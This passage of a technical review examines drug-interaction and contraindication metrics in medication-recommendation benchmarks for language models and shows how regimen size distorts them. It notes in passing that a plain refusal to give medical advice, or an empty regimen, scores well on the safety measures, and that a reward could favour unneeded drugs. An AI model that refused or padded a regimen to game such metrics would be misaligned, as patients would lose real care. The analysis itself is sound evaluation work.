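Researchers can make severe interactions more visible by reporting the share of patients with at least one, which is the any-flag rate restricted to severe flags. This share doesn't shrink when a system adds harmless drugs.

### Counting only severe interactions in MedConsultBench

The simplest graded metric uses a severity threshold. Interactions above the threshold count as 1 and all others count as 0. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of metric to test language models as online doctors.

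The team, from the Chinese company Meituan, built the benchmark from 35,792 real online consultations in 17 medical departments. A model questions a simulated patient for up to 20 turns, gives a ranked list of diagnoses and proposes a treatment. The patient then raises a new constraint, such as cost, and the model revises the plan. The benchmark has 22 metrics, and three of the main ones concern the safety of the proposed drugs:

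- **Severe interaction rate:** the number of drug pairs with a major or contraindicated interaction, divided by all pairs in the regimen.
- **Profile conflict rate:** the number of drugs that conflict with a fact about the patient, such as kidney failure or pregnancy, divided by all drugs in the regimen.
- **Safety pass rate:** the share of treatment plans with no serious violation, including absolute contraindications, severe interactions and large dosing errors.

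Both conflict rates are averages over patients. Qiao and colleagues add a tiny number to each denominator, so the interaction rate for a regimen with one drug is 0 instead of undefined. The profile conflict rate has no severity threshold, so it can include less serious problems.

They tested 19 models and calculated the same metrics for real consultations. The table shows some of the results. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

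| Model | Severe interaction rate | Profile conflict rate | Safety pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.060 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 0.038 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.035 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.1, medium | 0.031 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.023 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.019 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
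| GPT-5.1, high | 0.015 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Doctors in real consultations | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.95 |

The nine models in the thinking group had severe interaction rates from 0.015 to 0.025, and the other ten had rates from 0.031 to 0.060. These rates are more serious than they look because they exclude minor and moderate interactions. If each regimen had four drugs, and therefore six pairs, a rate of 0.060 would mean about one severe interaction for every three patients, and GPT-5.1's rate of 0.015 would mean one for every 11.

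GPT-5.1 has the lowest conflict rates, but Gemini 3 Pro has the highest pass rate. The pass rate also covers dosing errors and counts a plan with several violations only once, so the two measures can rank the models differently. The difference may also be noise. When a language model scored the same 50 answers twice, the pass-or-fail results differed by 0.08 on average, which suggests about four verdicts changed.

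The doctors' scores also require caution. Qiao and colleagues used real prescriptions to help set the severity threshold, so combinations that doctors often prescribe may have been less likely to count as severe. About 5% of the doctors' plans still failed the safety check. Since their plans had almost no drug conflicts, most of the failures probably involved doses or routes of administration.

Qiao and colleagues also describe a rule to stop good results elsewhere from hiding a dangerous prescription. A model with even one serious violation in the whole test cannot score above 0.45 overall. Every model has a severe interaction rate above zero, so the limit should apply to all 19. But 13 have published scores above 0.45, up to 0.81, so the published scores don't seem to include the rule. If they did, those 13 models would all tie at 0.45, and a model with one dangerous prescription could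 get the same overall score as a model with hundreds.

A model can also score well on the safety pass rate without proposing any treatment. In a check on 50 cases, Qiao and colleagues found that a plain refusal to give medical advice passed 95% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-5.1. A refusal contains no drugs, so its 5% of failures were probably scoring errors.

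## How does the number of proposed drugs change the score?

Set size, the number of drugs in a regimen, affects almost every rate described so far, but not always in the same direction. A larger regimen has more pairs of drugs and so more chances to be flagged, but its pairwise interaction rate can be lower. When two systems propose different numbers of drugs, the difference in their scores may be due almost entirely to set size.

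### How each rate responds to set size

A regimen of k drugs has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of drugs roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Suppose each pair has a 1% chance of a flag, independently of the others. The chance that a regimen contains at least one flag is:

1 − 0.99^(k(k − 1)/2)

The table shows what happens to each rate if the clinicians ordered ten drugs and a system proposes five, ten or 20.

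| | 5 drugs | 10 drugs | 20 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10 | 45 | 190 |
| Expected flagged pairs | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.90 |
| Pairwise interaction rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Flags per drug | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| Any-flag rate | 10% | 36% | 85% |
| Reference-normalised rate | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The pairwise rate stays the same because flagged pairs and total pairs grow in proportion. The reference-normalised rate has a fixed denominator, the 45 pairs in the clinicians' regimen, so it rises in proportion to the number of flagged pairs until it reaches its cap of 1. The any-flag rate rises steeply at first and then levels off near 100%.

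Real flags are not independent. A few drugs, such as warfarin, interact with many others, so flags cluster in regimens that contain these drugs. For the same average number of flags, clustering leaves more patients with none, so the any-flag rate is lower than in the table.

Contraindication flags increase more slowly than interaction flags, because this check compares each drug with the patient's diagnoses and not with the other drugs. If each drug had an independent 1% chance of being contraindicated, 5% of patients with five proposed drugs would have at least one flag, rising to 10% with ten drugs and 18% with 20.

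### Adding harmless drugs and removing harmful ones

The example patient's five drugs include three flagged pairs and one contraindicated drug, lisinopril. Suppose a system adds five drugs with no interactions or contraindications.

| Rate | Original 5 drugs | 10 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise interaction rate | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/45 = 0.07 |
| Flags per drug | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Any-flag rate | 1 | 1 |
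| Reference-normalised interaction rate | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Share of drugs with a contraindication | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/10 = 0.10 |

The patient still has every original problem and now takes twice as many drugs, but the pairwise rate has fallen by more than three-quarters. The any-flag and reference-normalised rates correctly show no improvement.

Adding a drug can lower the pairwise rate even if the drug causes a new interaction. If a regimen has k drugs and F flagged pairs, the rate falls whenever the new drug adds fewer than 2F/(k − 1) flagged pairs. The example patient has five drugs and three flagged pairs, so the threshold is 6/4, or 1.5. A sixth drug that interacts with one of the other five would therefore lower the rate from 0.30 to 4/15, or about 0.27.

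Removing a dangerous drug can raise the rate. Without lisinopril, the patient has two flagged pairs out of six, and the rate rises to 0.33. Removing warfarin also raises it to 0.33, even though the bleeding risk from its interaction disappears. Only removing trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which is in two flagged pairs, would lower the rate.

A system that prescribed all 131 of SafeDrug's drug codes to every patient would have a pairwise rate of 5.3%, the share of all possible pairs that are on SafeDrug's interaction list. That is lower than SafeDrug's own 5.9% and the clinicians' 8.1%, but each patient would have 448 flagged pairs.

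A regimen with no drugs has no flags, so it gets a perfect score on every rate if researchers count zero divided by zero as zero.

### Over-prescribing by earlier language models

In the LAMO study, Zhao and colleagues tested language models from 2023 and 2024 on MIMIC-III before training them for the task. Most of the models proposed far more drugs than the average of 22.93 that clinicians ordered.

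| Model | Average number of drugs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.15 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| Qwen-14B | 35.13 | 0.234 | 0.315 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.46 | 0.265 | 0.592 |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 82.96 | 0.212 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4 | 85.83 | 0.235 | 0.825 |
| MedAlpaca-13B | 139.01 | 0.175 | 0.923 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 149.43 | 0.167 | 0.989 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 150.94 | 0.166 | 0.999 |
| LAMO | 23.66 | 0.637 | 0.649 |

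LLaMA-3 approved nearly all of the 151 candidate drugs for every patient. MedAlpaca and PMC-LLaMA had the same problem despite their medical training.

Zhao and colleagues' question probably made the lists longer. For each candidate drug, the model had to answer Yes or No to whether it was "effective and safe for the patient". Because the model judged each drug separately, it could not take into account that it had already approved three drugs for the same problem. The question also didn't cover whether the patient needed the drug.

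Small errors add up over 151 questions. GPT-4's recall implies that it found about 19 of the 23 drugs the clinicians had ordered. It also answered Yes for about 67 drugs they had not ordered, or about half of the unordered drugs it was asked about.

LAMO reduces the excess by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on past prescriptions. Each training example gives a patient, a candidate drug and the correct answer, Yes or No. Zhao and colleagues train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each drug, but they found that five or ten adapters shared between groups of drugs still worked well. Although LAMO considers one drug at a time, it proposes about as many drugs as clinicians do.

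The study measured only accuracy, but the number of drug pairs shows how much the choice of interaction rate would matter. A regimen of GPT-4's average length has about 3,640 pairs, compared with 250 at the clinicians' average length. If the same share of pairs were flagged in both, the pairwise rates would be identical, but the GPT-4 regimen would have over 14 times as many flagged pairs.

ChatGLM has the opposite problem. It proposed an average of 0.15 drugs per patient, so it proposed none for at least 85% of patients. At most 7.5% could have had two or more, so its any-flag rate for interactions could not exceed 7.5%, whichever drugs it proposed. It would look very safe even though it missed 99.9% of the drugs that clinicians ordered.

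### Do newer models still propose too many drugs?

Some newer models propose fewer drugs than clinicians do. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on MIMIC-III without fine-tuning them. It reports the share of proposed drug pairs that interact according to TWOSIDES. The last column below estimates the number of interacting pairs per regimen by multiplying this share by the number of pairs in a regimen of average length.

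| | Average number of drugs | Pairwise interaction rate | Estimated flagged pairs per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.03 | 6.0% | 23 |
| Recorded prescriptions | 19.58 | 8.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 13.41 | 9.2% | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.37 | 11.6% | 7 |

The interaction rate and the number of flagged pairs rank these regimens in opposite orders. GPT-4o has the lowest rate but the most flagged pairs, while GPT-5-mini has the highest rate but the fewest flagged pairs.

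One likely reason is that commonly used drugs interact with each other more often than random pairs do, as the rates of 8.1% and 5.3% on SafeDrug's list suggest. A longer regimen tends to include less common drugs, which brings its rate closer to the average for the whole list.

Other factors also affect the rate, since models that proposed similar numbers of drugs had different rates. COGNet, an older neural network in the same comparison, proposed 29.84 drugs and had a rate of 7.9%, well above GPT-4o's 6.0% for a similar number. LEAP proposed 13.85 drugs, about as many as GPT-5, but had a lower rate of 7.3%.

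RxEval gives another view of newer models, though it has no interaction rate. Its questions list about seven drugs on average, of which two are correct, and the model decides how many to choose. Chen and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1 | 85.8 |
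| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 71.5 |

Language models differ in whether they propose too many or too few drugs. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 have higher precision than recall, which suggests that they tend to choose too few. The two Gemini models tend to choose too many, and this tendency is much stronger in Llama-3.1-8B.

Whether a model appears to over-prescribe also depends on which orders the researchers count. On the MIMIC-III data that Wang and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed over three times as many drugs as the recorded prescriptions contain. But its average of 17.25 drugs is below the clinicians' averages of 19.58 and 22.93 in the other two MIMIC-III studies. Those studies kept different patients and orders, so some of Claude's apparent excess may be drugs that clinicians ordered but Wang and colleagues excluded when processing the data.

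### How much of SafeRx-Agent's safety score comes from size?

Wang and colleagues also prompted several models directly on MIMIC-IV, without SafeRx-Agent's specialist experts or safety filter. The table compares three of these models with the recorded prescriptions. HuatuoGPT-o1 is an open medical model.

| | Average number of drugs | Recall | Binary interaction score | Score expected from size alone |
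|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 4.19 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Recorded prescriptions | 9.17 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.62 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.70 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1 (the cap) |

The last column is an estimate based on the reference-normalised formula in the paper's appendix. It assumes that a model's drug pairs interact exactly as often as the clinicians' pairs do, so that only the number of pairs differs. For a model that proposes k drugs on average, the expected score is:

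0.3013 × k(k − 1) / (9.17 × 8.17)

The denominator is about 74.9. For GPT-5.2, the number of drugs alone would raise the score from 0.30 to 0.50, and the remaining 0.22 suggests that its drug pairs also interact more often. Claude's regimens contain so many drugs that the expected score reaches the cap, so we can infer little from its high score about which drugs it chose.

HuatuoGPT-o1 seems to propose interacting drug pairs more densely than clinicians do, even though its lower score (0.23 against their 0.30) makes it look safer. Its regimens are less than half as long as theirs, and its score is over four times what that length predicts. It also missed 86% of the drugs the clinicians ordered.

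This estimate is rough because it uses published averages instead of results for each patient. HuatuoGPT-o1's score would mean 8.7 flagged pairs per patient, but a regimen of 4.19 drugs has only about 6.7 pairs in total. The contradiction probably comes from patients with short recorded prescriptions. When clinicians ordered only two drugs, a single flagged pair gives the maximum score of 1. Such patients can raise the average a great deal, so the estimate doesn't show that HuatuoGPT-o1's pairs are four times as likely to interact.

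The estimate also fails if the scores are any-flag rates, as the caption of the safety table states. In that case, if flags are independent and each pair has the same chance of a flag as in the clinicians' regimens, regimen size alone would give 0.06 for HuatuoGPT-o1, 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and 0.83 for Claude. All three models scored higher, so HuatuoGPT-o1 again seems to have more interactions than its short regimens would suggest.

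A simpler check is to compare the clinicians with systems that propose about as many drugs. Seven of the tested setups without a safety filter averaged within one drug of the clinicians' 9.17. Their interaction scores ranged from 0.39, for the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B, to 0.67, for SafeRx-Agent with Gemma 3. All seven scored above the clinicians' 0.30, so the number of drugs cannot fully explain the high scores. Similar averages can still hide differences between patients, though. A system that gives everyone nine drugs will propose too many for patients who need three, and the reference-normalised formula penalises those cases heavily.

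Regimen size explains more of the contraindication scores. Under the appendix formula, these scores should grow in proportion to the number of drugs. Scaling up the clinicians' 0.43% gives 0.54% for GPT-5.2 and 0.92% for Claude. The published scores are 0.67% and 1.06%, so most of the difference between Claude and the clinicians could come from longer regimens. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 0.35%, again below the clinicians but above the 0.20% expected from the number of drugs it proposed.

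### Larger regimens to avoid missed drugs

Adding a drug can never lower the interaction or contraindication count, so these counts favour short regimens. Trying to avoid missed drugs favours longer ones. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Conformal Severity Control, that enlarges regimens until the missed drugs are, on average, close enough to ones on the list.

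In this method, "severity" has nothing to do with how badly an interaction could harm a patient. It measures how far each drug the clinicians ordered is from the closest proposed drug in the ATC classification:

severity = 1 − (number of ATC levels shared with the closest proposed drug) / 4

A match at level 4 has a severity of 0, and a drug whose closest match is in a different main group has a severity of 1. If a system proposes no drugs, every recorded drug has a severity of 1.

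The example patient's clinicians ordered four drugs. Three have a severity of 0, because the proposal includes warfarin and amlodipine, and simvastatin matches atorvastatin at ATC level 4. The fourth, cefalexin, is missing from the proposal but shares two ATC levels with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, so its severity is 0.5. The average severity is 0.5/4, or 0.125, which equals the strictest limit that Gu and colleagues tested. The proposal scores this well even though it has three interactions and a contraindicated drug.

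ATC distance can also differ from medical similarity. If a clinician ordered simvastatin, proposing ezetimibe, a different kind of cholesterol drug, would have a severity of 0.25. Proposing a tablet that combines simvastatin with ezetimibe would have a severity of 0.5, even though the tablet contains the drug the clinician ordered, because combination products belong to a separate level 3 group.

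The method works on top of any model that gives each candidate drug a score from 0 to 1:

1. The developer chooses a tolerance, the highest average severity to accept.
2. The system tries a high cutoff and proposes only drugs that score at least that much.
3. It measures the severity for a separate group of past patients.
4. It lowers the cutoff, adding more drugs, until the result meets the tolerance.

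For n past patients, the test in the final step is:

(sum of the patients' average severities + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ tolerance

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result in the next patient. It lengthens the regimens by about two drugs when only 25 past patients are available and by less than 0.2 when there are 3,826. With this allowance, the expected severity for a new patient is guaranteed to stay within the tolerance, as long as new patients resemble the past ones. The guarantee doesn't cover a different hospital or a later period in which prescribing has changed.

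Gu and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-IV with 300 drug codes and a fine-tuned medical language model, Meerkat-8B. A stricter version takes the quarter of each patient's drugs with the most distant matches and limits their average severity. The number of pairs in the table is estimated from the average set size.

| Severity limited | Tolerance | Average number of drugs | Approximate pairs | Precision | Recall |
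|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded drugs | 0.35 | 11.66 | 62 | 0.522 | 0.551 |
| All recorded drugs | 0.25 | 16.38 | 126 | 0.443 | 0.661 |
| All recorded drugs | 0.125 | 28.53 | 393 | 0.315 | 0.813 |
| Worst quarter | 0.35 | 30.94 | 463 | 0.298 | 0.833 |
| Worst quarter | 0.25 | 40.83 | 813 | 0.240 | 0.888 |
| Worst quarter | 0.125 | 62.87 | 1,945 | 0.166 | 0.945 |

The precision and recall figures imply that clinicians ordered about 11 drugs per patient. At the strictest setting, the model proposes nearly six times as many and still misses some of the drugs clinicians ordered. Gu and colleagues don't report interaction rates, but if 1% of drug pairs were flagged, the average patient would have 0.6 flags at the loosest setting and 19 at the strictest. A doctor might choose from a list of 63 drugs, but the list isn't suitable as a regimen.

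The study also shows how a larger set can look like a better choice of drugs. For patients in four disease groups, Gu and colleagues checked whether the proposals included the drugs recorded for the patient's disease. The share with an exact match was 51.6% when the language model used a cutoff of 0.25 and 94.1% with Conformal Severity Control. Conformal Severity Control lowered the cutoff to about 0.07, and Gu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger sets this produced.

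Gu and colleagues then made a fairer comparison with a simple rule that gives every patient the 16 drugs with the highest scores. Conformal Severity Control proposed 16.38 drugs on average, with a severity of 0.244. The simple rule had a lower severity of 0.221, but its F1 was also lower, at 0.462 compared with 0.510. With about the same number of drugs, the method therefore did not bring the proposals closer to the missed drugs. Its advantage is that a developer can set the acceptable severity in advance. Gu and colleagues say that the link between their severity measure and clinical harm needs further study.

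### What to report with an interaction or contraindication rate

A paper should report how much set size varies between patients, as well as the average set sizes of the system and the clinicians, because averages can hide large differences in the number of pairs. A system that proposes ten drugs for every patient produces 45 pairs per patient. One that proposes five drugs for half of the patients and 15 for the rest has the same average set size but produces an average of 57.5 pairs per patient.

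Evaluations should report recall alongside the safety rate, because recall reveals when a system avoids flags by leaving out treatment. But a system can raise its recall by proposing almost every drug, as LLaMA-3 did. The average number of flagged pairs per patient would reveal this overprescribing even when the pairwise rate is low.

Comparing regimens with the same number of drugs makes it easier to tell whether a system chooses safer combinations or just a different number of drugs. If a model scores each candidate drug, researchers can take the highest-scoring ones until the list is as long as the recorded prescription. They can ask a language model to list drugs in order of importance, then cut the list to that length. If the list is too short, the model would have to add more drugs.

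If each proposed regimen has the same number of drugs as the patient's recorded regimen, it also has the same number of drug pairs. The pairwise and reference-normalised rates are then equal for any patient with at least two drugs, so the choice between these two formulas doesn't affect that patient's score. A system also can't lower either rate by proposing more or fewer drugs.

The number of drugs that clinicians ordered isn't available when a system makes a real recommendation, so results matched to that number are useful for comparing systems but don't describe how one would behave in practice. Researchers should also publish results at the set size each system chose. A plot of flagged pairs against recall at several set sizes would show which system causes fewer flags while finding the same share of the clinicians' drugs.

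Researchers could also compare the system's interaction rate with that of a simple baseline. Gu and colleagues include one that gives every patient the same most commonly prescribed drugs. If the system did no better than such a list of the same length as its regimens, its rate would be no evidence that it had learned to avoid interactions.

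## What happens when a system is built to lower the measured rate?

Developers can use a list of interactions or contraindications to build a system as well as to score it. They can add the list to the system at four points.

| Point of entry | Example | What the list does |
|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | SafeDrug | Adds to the model's error when two interacting drugs both get high scores |
| Reward | FLAME | Lowers the credit for edits that raise the interaction rate |
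| Selection | Agarwal and colleagues | Limits the number of flagged pairs in the final regimen |
| Filter | SafeRx-Agent | Picks out drugs for a language model to keep or remove |

All four can lower the measured rate, usually with some loss of accuracy. But the final score often comes from the same list the system had access to, so a low rate is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a system without that access.

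### A penalty during training

A model that learns only from past prescriptions also learns the interactions in them. FLAME's first stage, which is trained this way, had an interaction rate of 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.7% in the clinicians' prescriptions. SafeDrug counters this with a penalty for interactions.

SafeDrug gives each drug a score between 0 and 1 and proposes the drugs that score above 0.5. During training, it multiplies the two scores in every listed pair and adds up the products. Suppose the example patient's scores are 0.9 for warfarin, 0.8 for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, 0.7 for lisinopril, 0.6 for simvastatin and 0.9 for amlodipine. Counting each pair once, the penalty is:

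0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.82

Cutting the antibiotic's score to 0.4 lowers the penalty to 1.18. The same cut to any other drug's score would help less, because the antibiotic is in two of the three pairs. The penalty uses scores instead of a count of flagged pairs because training works by small adjustments, and the count doesn't change until a score crosses 0.5.

Yang and colleagues then combine the penalty with the usual prediction error:

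loss = β × prediction error + (1 − β) × interaction penalty

The weight β is 1 while the patient's interaction rate is at or below a target, so the model learns only to match the recorded prescription. Above the target, β falls:

β = max( 0, 1 − (rate − target) / K )

The constant K sets how quickly the penalty's weight increases. With a target of 0.06 and a K of 0.6, the example patient's rate of 0.30 gives a β of 0.6.

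Yang and colleagues trained separate models for nine targets. The table shows five of them, and the last column gives the number of flagged pairs, estimated from the average set size.

| Target | Measured interaction rate | Average number of drugs | Jaccard similarity | Estimated flagged pairs per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.007 | 13.8 | 0.420 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 17.6 | 0.474 | 3.7 |
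| 0.04 | 0.038 | 18.9 | 0.508 | 6.4 |
| 0.06 | 0.059 | 19.9 | 0.521 | 11.1 |
| 0.08 | 0.072 | 20.8 | 0.525 | 14.8 |

Lowering the target rate from 0.08 to 0.04 removes more than half of the flagged pairs and reduces Jaccard similarity by only 0.017. Lowering it from 0.04 to 0.00 reduces similarity by five times as much and shortens the regimens by five drugs.

Safety, accuracy and regimen size all changed together, so the table can't show how far SafeDrug learned to choose safer combinations. A rough calculation suggests that shorter regimens account for about half of the fall from 6.4 to 0.6 flagged pairs, and safer combinations for the rest. If the 13.8-drug regimens had kept the rate of 0.038, they would have had about 3.4 flagged pairs.

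The measured rate can still exceed the target, as it did for the four lowest targets, from 0.00 to 0.03. The penalty affects what the model learns, but nothing checks the finished regimen. In the same study, GAMENet had a target of 0.05 and produced a rate of 0.086, higher than the clinicians' 0.081.

### A reward for each edit

FLAME's first stage judges each candidate drug separately and produces a list. A second stage, also a language model, then adds and removes drugs. Fan and colleagues train this second stage by giving every intermediate list a value:

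value = Jaccard similarity − α × interaction rate − b × share of drugs outside the allowed list

Each edit earns credit equal to the change in value. The finished list also earns credit based on how it compares with the model's other lists for the same patient. Developers raise α to put more weight on avoiding interactions.

The next table applies this to the example patient, whose proposal has a Jaccard similarity of 0.29 and an interaction rate of 0.30. All the drugs are on the allowed list, so the last term is zero.

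| Edit | New Jaccard | New interaction rate | Credit if α = 0.5 | Credit if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 0.33 | 0.17 | +0.11 | +0.31 |
| Remove lisinopril | 0.33 | 0.33 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Add an unneeded drug with no interactions | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.01 | +0.16 |

The first row shows what the developers want. In the other two, the quirks of the pairwise rate affect training. With the stronger penalty, removing lisinopril lowers the model's reward, and the reward has no contraindication term to offset this. The model is also rewarded for adding a drug the patient doesn't need.

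A system gains less from padding a regimen with unneeded drugs when the regimen is already long. For a regimen of FLAME's average length and accuracy, with an interaction rate of 13%, α would have to exceed about 1.4 before the system was rewarded for adding an unneeded drug. FLAME also proposed slightly fewer drugs than clinicians in the main accuracy comparison, 22.2 against 23.4, so it shows no sign of padding there. Ruling out padding at stricter settings would require the number of drugs proposed at each value of α.

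Fan and colleagues plot Jaccard similarity against interaction rate to show how much similarity is lost as the interaction rate is lowered. They find that FLAME balances the two better than the other systems with an adjustable penalty. FLAME's second stage makes only about two edits per patient, to lists that average 21 drugs, and raises Jaccard similarity from 0.479 to 0.484. Its main benefit is that developers can adjust the interaction rate, which the first stage does not allow.

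A single penalty for everyone is a problem because a frail patient may tolerate less risk than a robust one. *RES-MR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward with a risk limit for each patient. The system represents each drug with separate factors for benefit and risk, and sets the limit using the patient's history and retrieved medical knowledge. This is closer to how doctors weigh risks, but past prescriptions help set the limit, so an earlier prescribing mistake could make a dangerous combination look acceptable.

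### Choosing the whole regimen at once

Agarwal and colleagues changed only the last step, in which a program turns a model's scores into a regimen. They took scores for 151 drugs from FLAME's first stage. For each patient, they set a limit on flagged pairs and required every method to propose the same number of drugs, 26.78 on average, so that no method could lower its rate by changing the number of drugs.

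They compared four ways of choosing the drugs:

- Greedy repair starts with the highest-scoring drugs, finds a flagged pair and removes the drug with the lower score. It repeats this until the regimen is within the limit, then fills the gaps with the best drugs that still fit.
- Degree-aware repair works the same way but always removes the drug with the most flagged pairs.
- Repair with swaps starts from the degree-aware result and exchanges one drug at a time for as long as this raises the total score.
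- Exact selection finds the highest-scoring regimen among all those that have the right size and stay within the limit.

Exact selection is an optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if drug i is in the regimen and 0 if it isn't, and let sᵢ be its score. For K drugs and at most B flagged pairs, the program solves:

maximise Σ sᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ = K and Σ xᵢxⱼ ≤ B

The last sum covers only the pairs on the interaction list. A standard solver found a provably best answer for every patient.

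A small conflict graph shows why removing one drug at a time can do worse. Each line joins two drugs that interact, and the regimen must have four drugs with no flagged pairs.

```
    B
    |
C — A — D      E    F    G
```

| Drug | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Greedy repair starts with A, B, C and D. A has the higher score in every flagged pair, so the method removes B, C and D one after another. Each removal looks sensible by itself, but the method ends up removing three good drugs to keep one. It then fills the gaps with E, F and G, for a total score of 1.65. Exact selection instead removes A and adds E, for a total of 2.70.

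Degree-aware repair would solve this case, because A has the most flagged pairs. It fails when the drug with the most conflicts is also by far the most valuable. Suppose the regimen needs three drugs, and A now scores 0.95 and interacts with B (0.40) and C (0.35). The spare drugs D (0.33) and E (0.30) have no interactions. The method removes A and ends with B, C and D, which total 1.08, while A, D and E would total 1.58. Swaps don't help, because restoring A would require removing both B and C, and the method exchanges one drug at a time.

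The results on MIMIC-III follow the same pattern. The table gives Jaccard similarity at three limits on the interaction rate.

| Method | Limit 0.136 | Limit 0.100 | Limit 0.080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy repair | 0.411 | 0.392 | 0.379 |
| Degree-aware repair | 0.416 | 0.404 | 0.394 |
| Repair with swaps | 0.419 | 0.406 | 0.396 |
| Exact selection | 0.421 | 0.411 | 0.403 |

Tightening the limit from 0.136 to 0.080 causes a loss of 0.018 with exact selection and 0.032 with greedy repair. So nearly half of the greedy method's loss comes from how it chooses drugs, not from the limit itself.

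Before any limit was applied, the proposed regimens contained an average of 15.2 correct drugs, meaning drugs that clinicians had ordered. At the strictest of the three limits, 14.7 remained with exact selection and 14.0 with greedy repair. Exact selection's advantage over repair with swaps was only about one correct drug for every six patients, but it was statistically clear and also appeared on a separate validation set and with three different ways of scaling the scores.

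Agarwal and colleagues imposed the lower interaction rate, so they don't present it as a finding. They ask how much accuracy each method keeps at a given rate, and state that the results don't establish clinical safety. Exact selection depends on the model's scores. If the model scored an essential drug too low, the solver would drop it as readily as a nonessential one.

### A filter after the model has answered

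In SafeRx-Agent's final step, a program looks up the proposed drugs in the interaction and contraindication tables, and a language model decides which flagged drugs to keep.

The model's prompt lists the flags and the number of interactions each drug has in the whole table. When two drugs interact, the prompt instructs the model to prefer removing the one that has more interactions overall and is less clinically necessary. For the example patient, the first part of this rule could count against warfarin, which interacts with many drugs. Removing warfarin would leave the patient without protection against stroke, whereas switching to a different antibiotic could resolve two of the three interactions. The prompt also favours keeping drugs that the patient took before, unless the interaction is severe. The table contains no severity ratings, so the model has to judge severity from what it learned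 in training.

Wang and colleagues report results with and without this filter for four language models. The table shows those for MIMIC-III.

| Model | Recall | Average number of drugs | Binary interaction score | Binary contraindication score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.265 → 0.228 | 4.70 → 3.85 | 0.577 → 0.439 | 0.0050 → 0.0000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.471 → 0.413 | 12.37 → 10.72 | 0.968 → 0.938 | 0.0048 → 0.0006 |
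| Qwen3-32B | 0.271 → 0.253 | 4.53 → 3.44 | 0.740 → 0.393 | 0.0090 → 0.0000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.312 → 0.257 | 7.30 → 5.39 | 0.817 → 0.365 | 0.0062 → 0.0000 |

With the filter, the systems found 7% to 18% fewer of the drugs clinicians had ordered. Wang and colleagues describe this as a small loss of recall in exchange for higher precision. That is fair for GPT-5.2 and Gemma, but Claude's precision hardly changed, rising from 0.195 to 0.197. The drugs the filter removed from Claude's regimens were therefore about as likely to be correct as the ones it kept.

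The Qwen3 row is less reliable. After filtering, its published precision and recall imply different numbers of correct drugs per patient, 0.8 and 1.4. On MIMIC-IV, its recall rose from 0.328 to 0.342 with the filter, which can't happen if the filter only removes drugs. The prompt lets the model suggest a replacement from the same therapeutic subgroup, so some replacements may have entered the final regimens. The two recall figures could also come from separate runs.

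Much of the improvement in the interaction scores could come from shorter regimens. When GPT-5.2's average fell from 4.70 to 3.85 drugs, the number of drug pairs in an average regimen fell by about 37%, while the interaction score fell by 24%. For Gemma, the pairs fell by 49% and the score by 55%. These figures don't prove that the filter did no better than chance, because the cap on the score hides some of the improvement and averages are a crude guide to individual patients. Wang and colleagues could test whether the filter beat chance by removing the same number of drugs at random from each regimen and scoring the result.

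GPT-5.2's contraindication score, by contrast, fell to zero after the filter removed 18% of the drugs from its regimens, so the filter was clearly finding the drugs that the table flags.

### When the filter and the score use the same tables

Wang and colleagues score the final regimens with the same tables that the filter uses, which makes the evaluation circular. If the contraindication table contained random combinations of drugs and diagnoses, a filter that removed every flagged drug would still score zero on that table, even though the patients would be no safer.

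The zeros on MIMIC-III show that the filter works as built. The program finds the entries, and three of the four language models almost always remove the flagged drugs. This test is useful because a language model can ignore its instructions. Claude, which scored 0.0006, kept a few flagged drugs. On MIMIC-IV, none of the four models reached zero.

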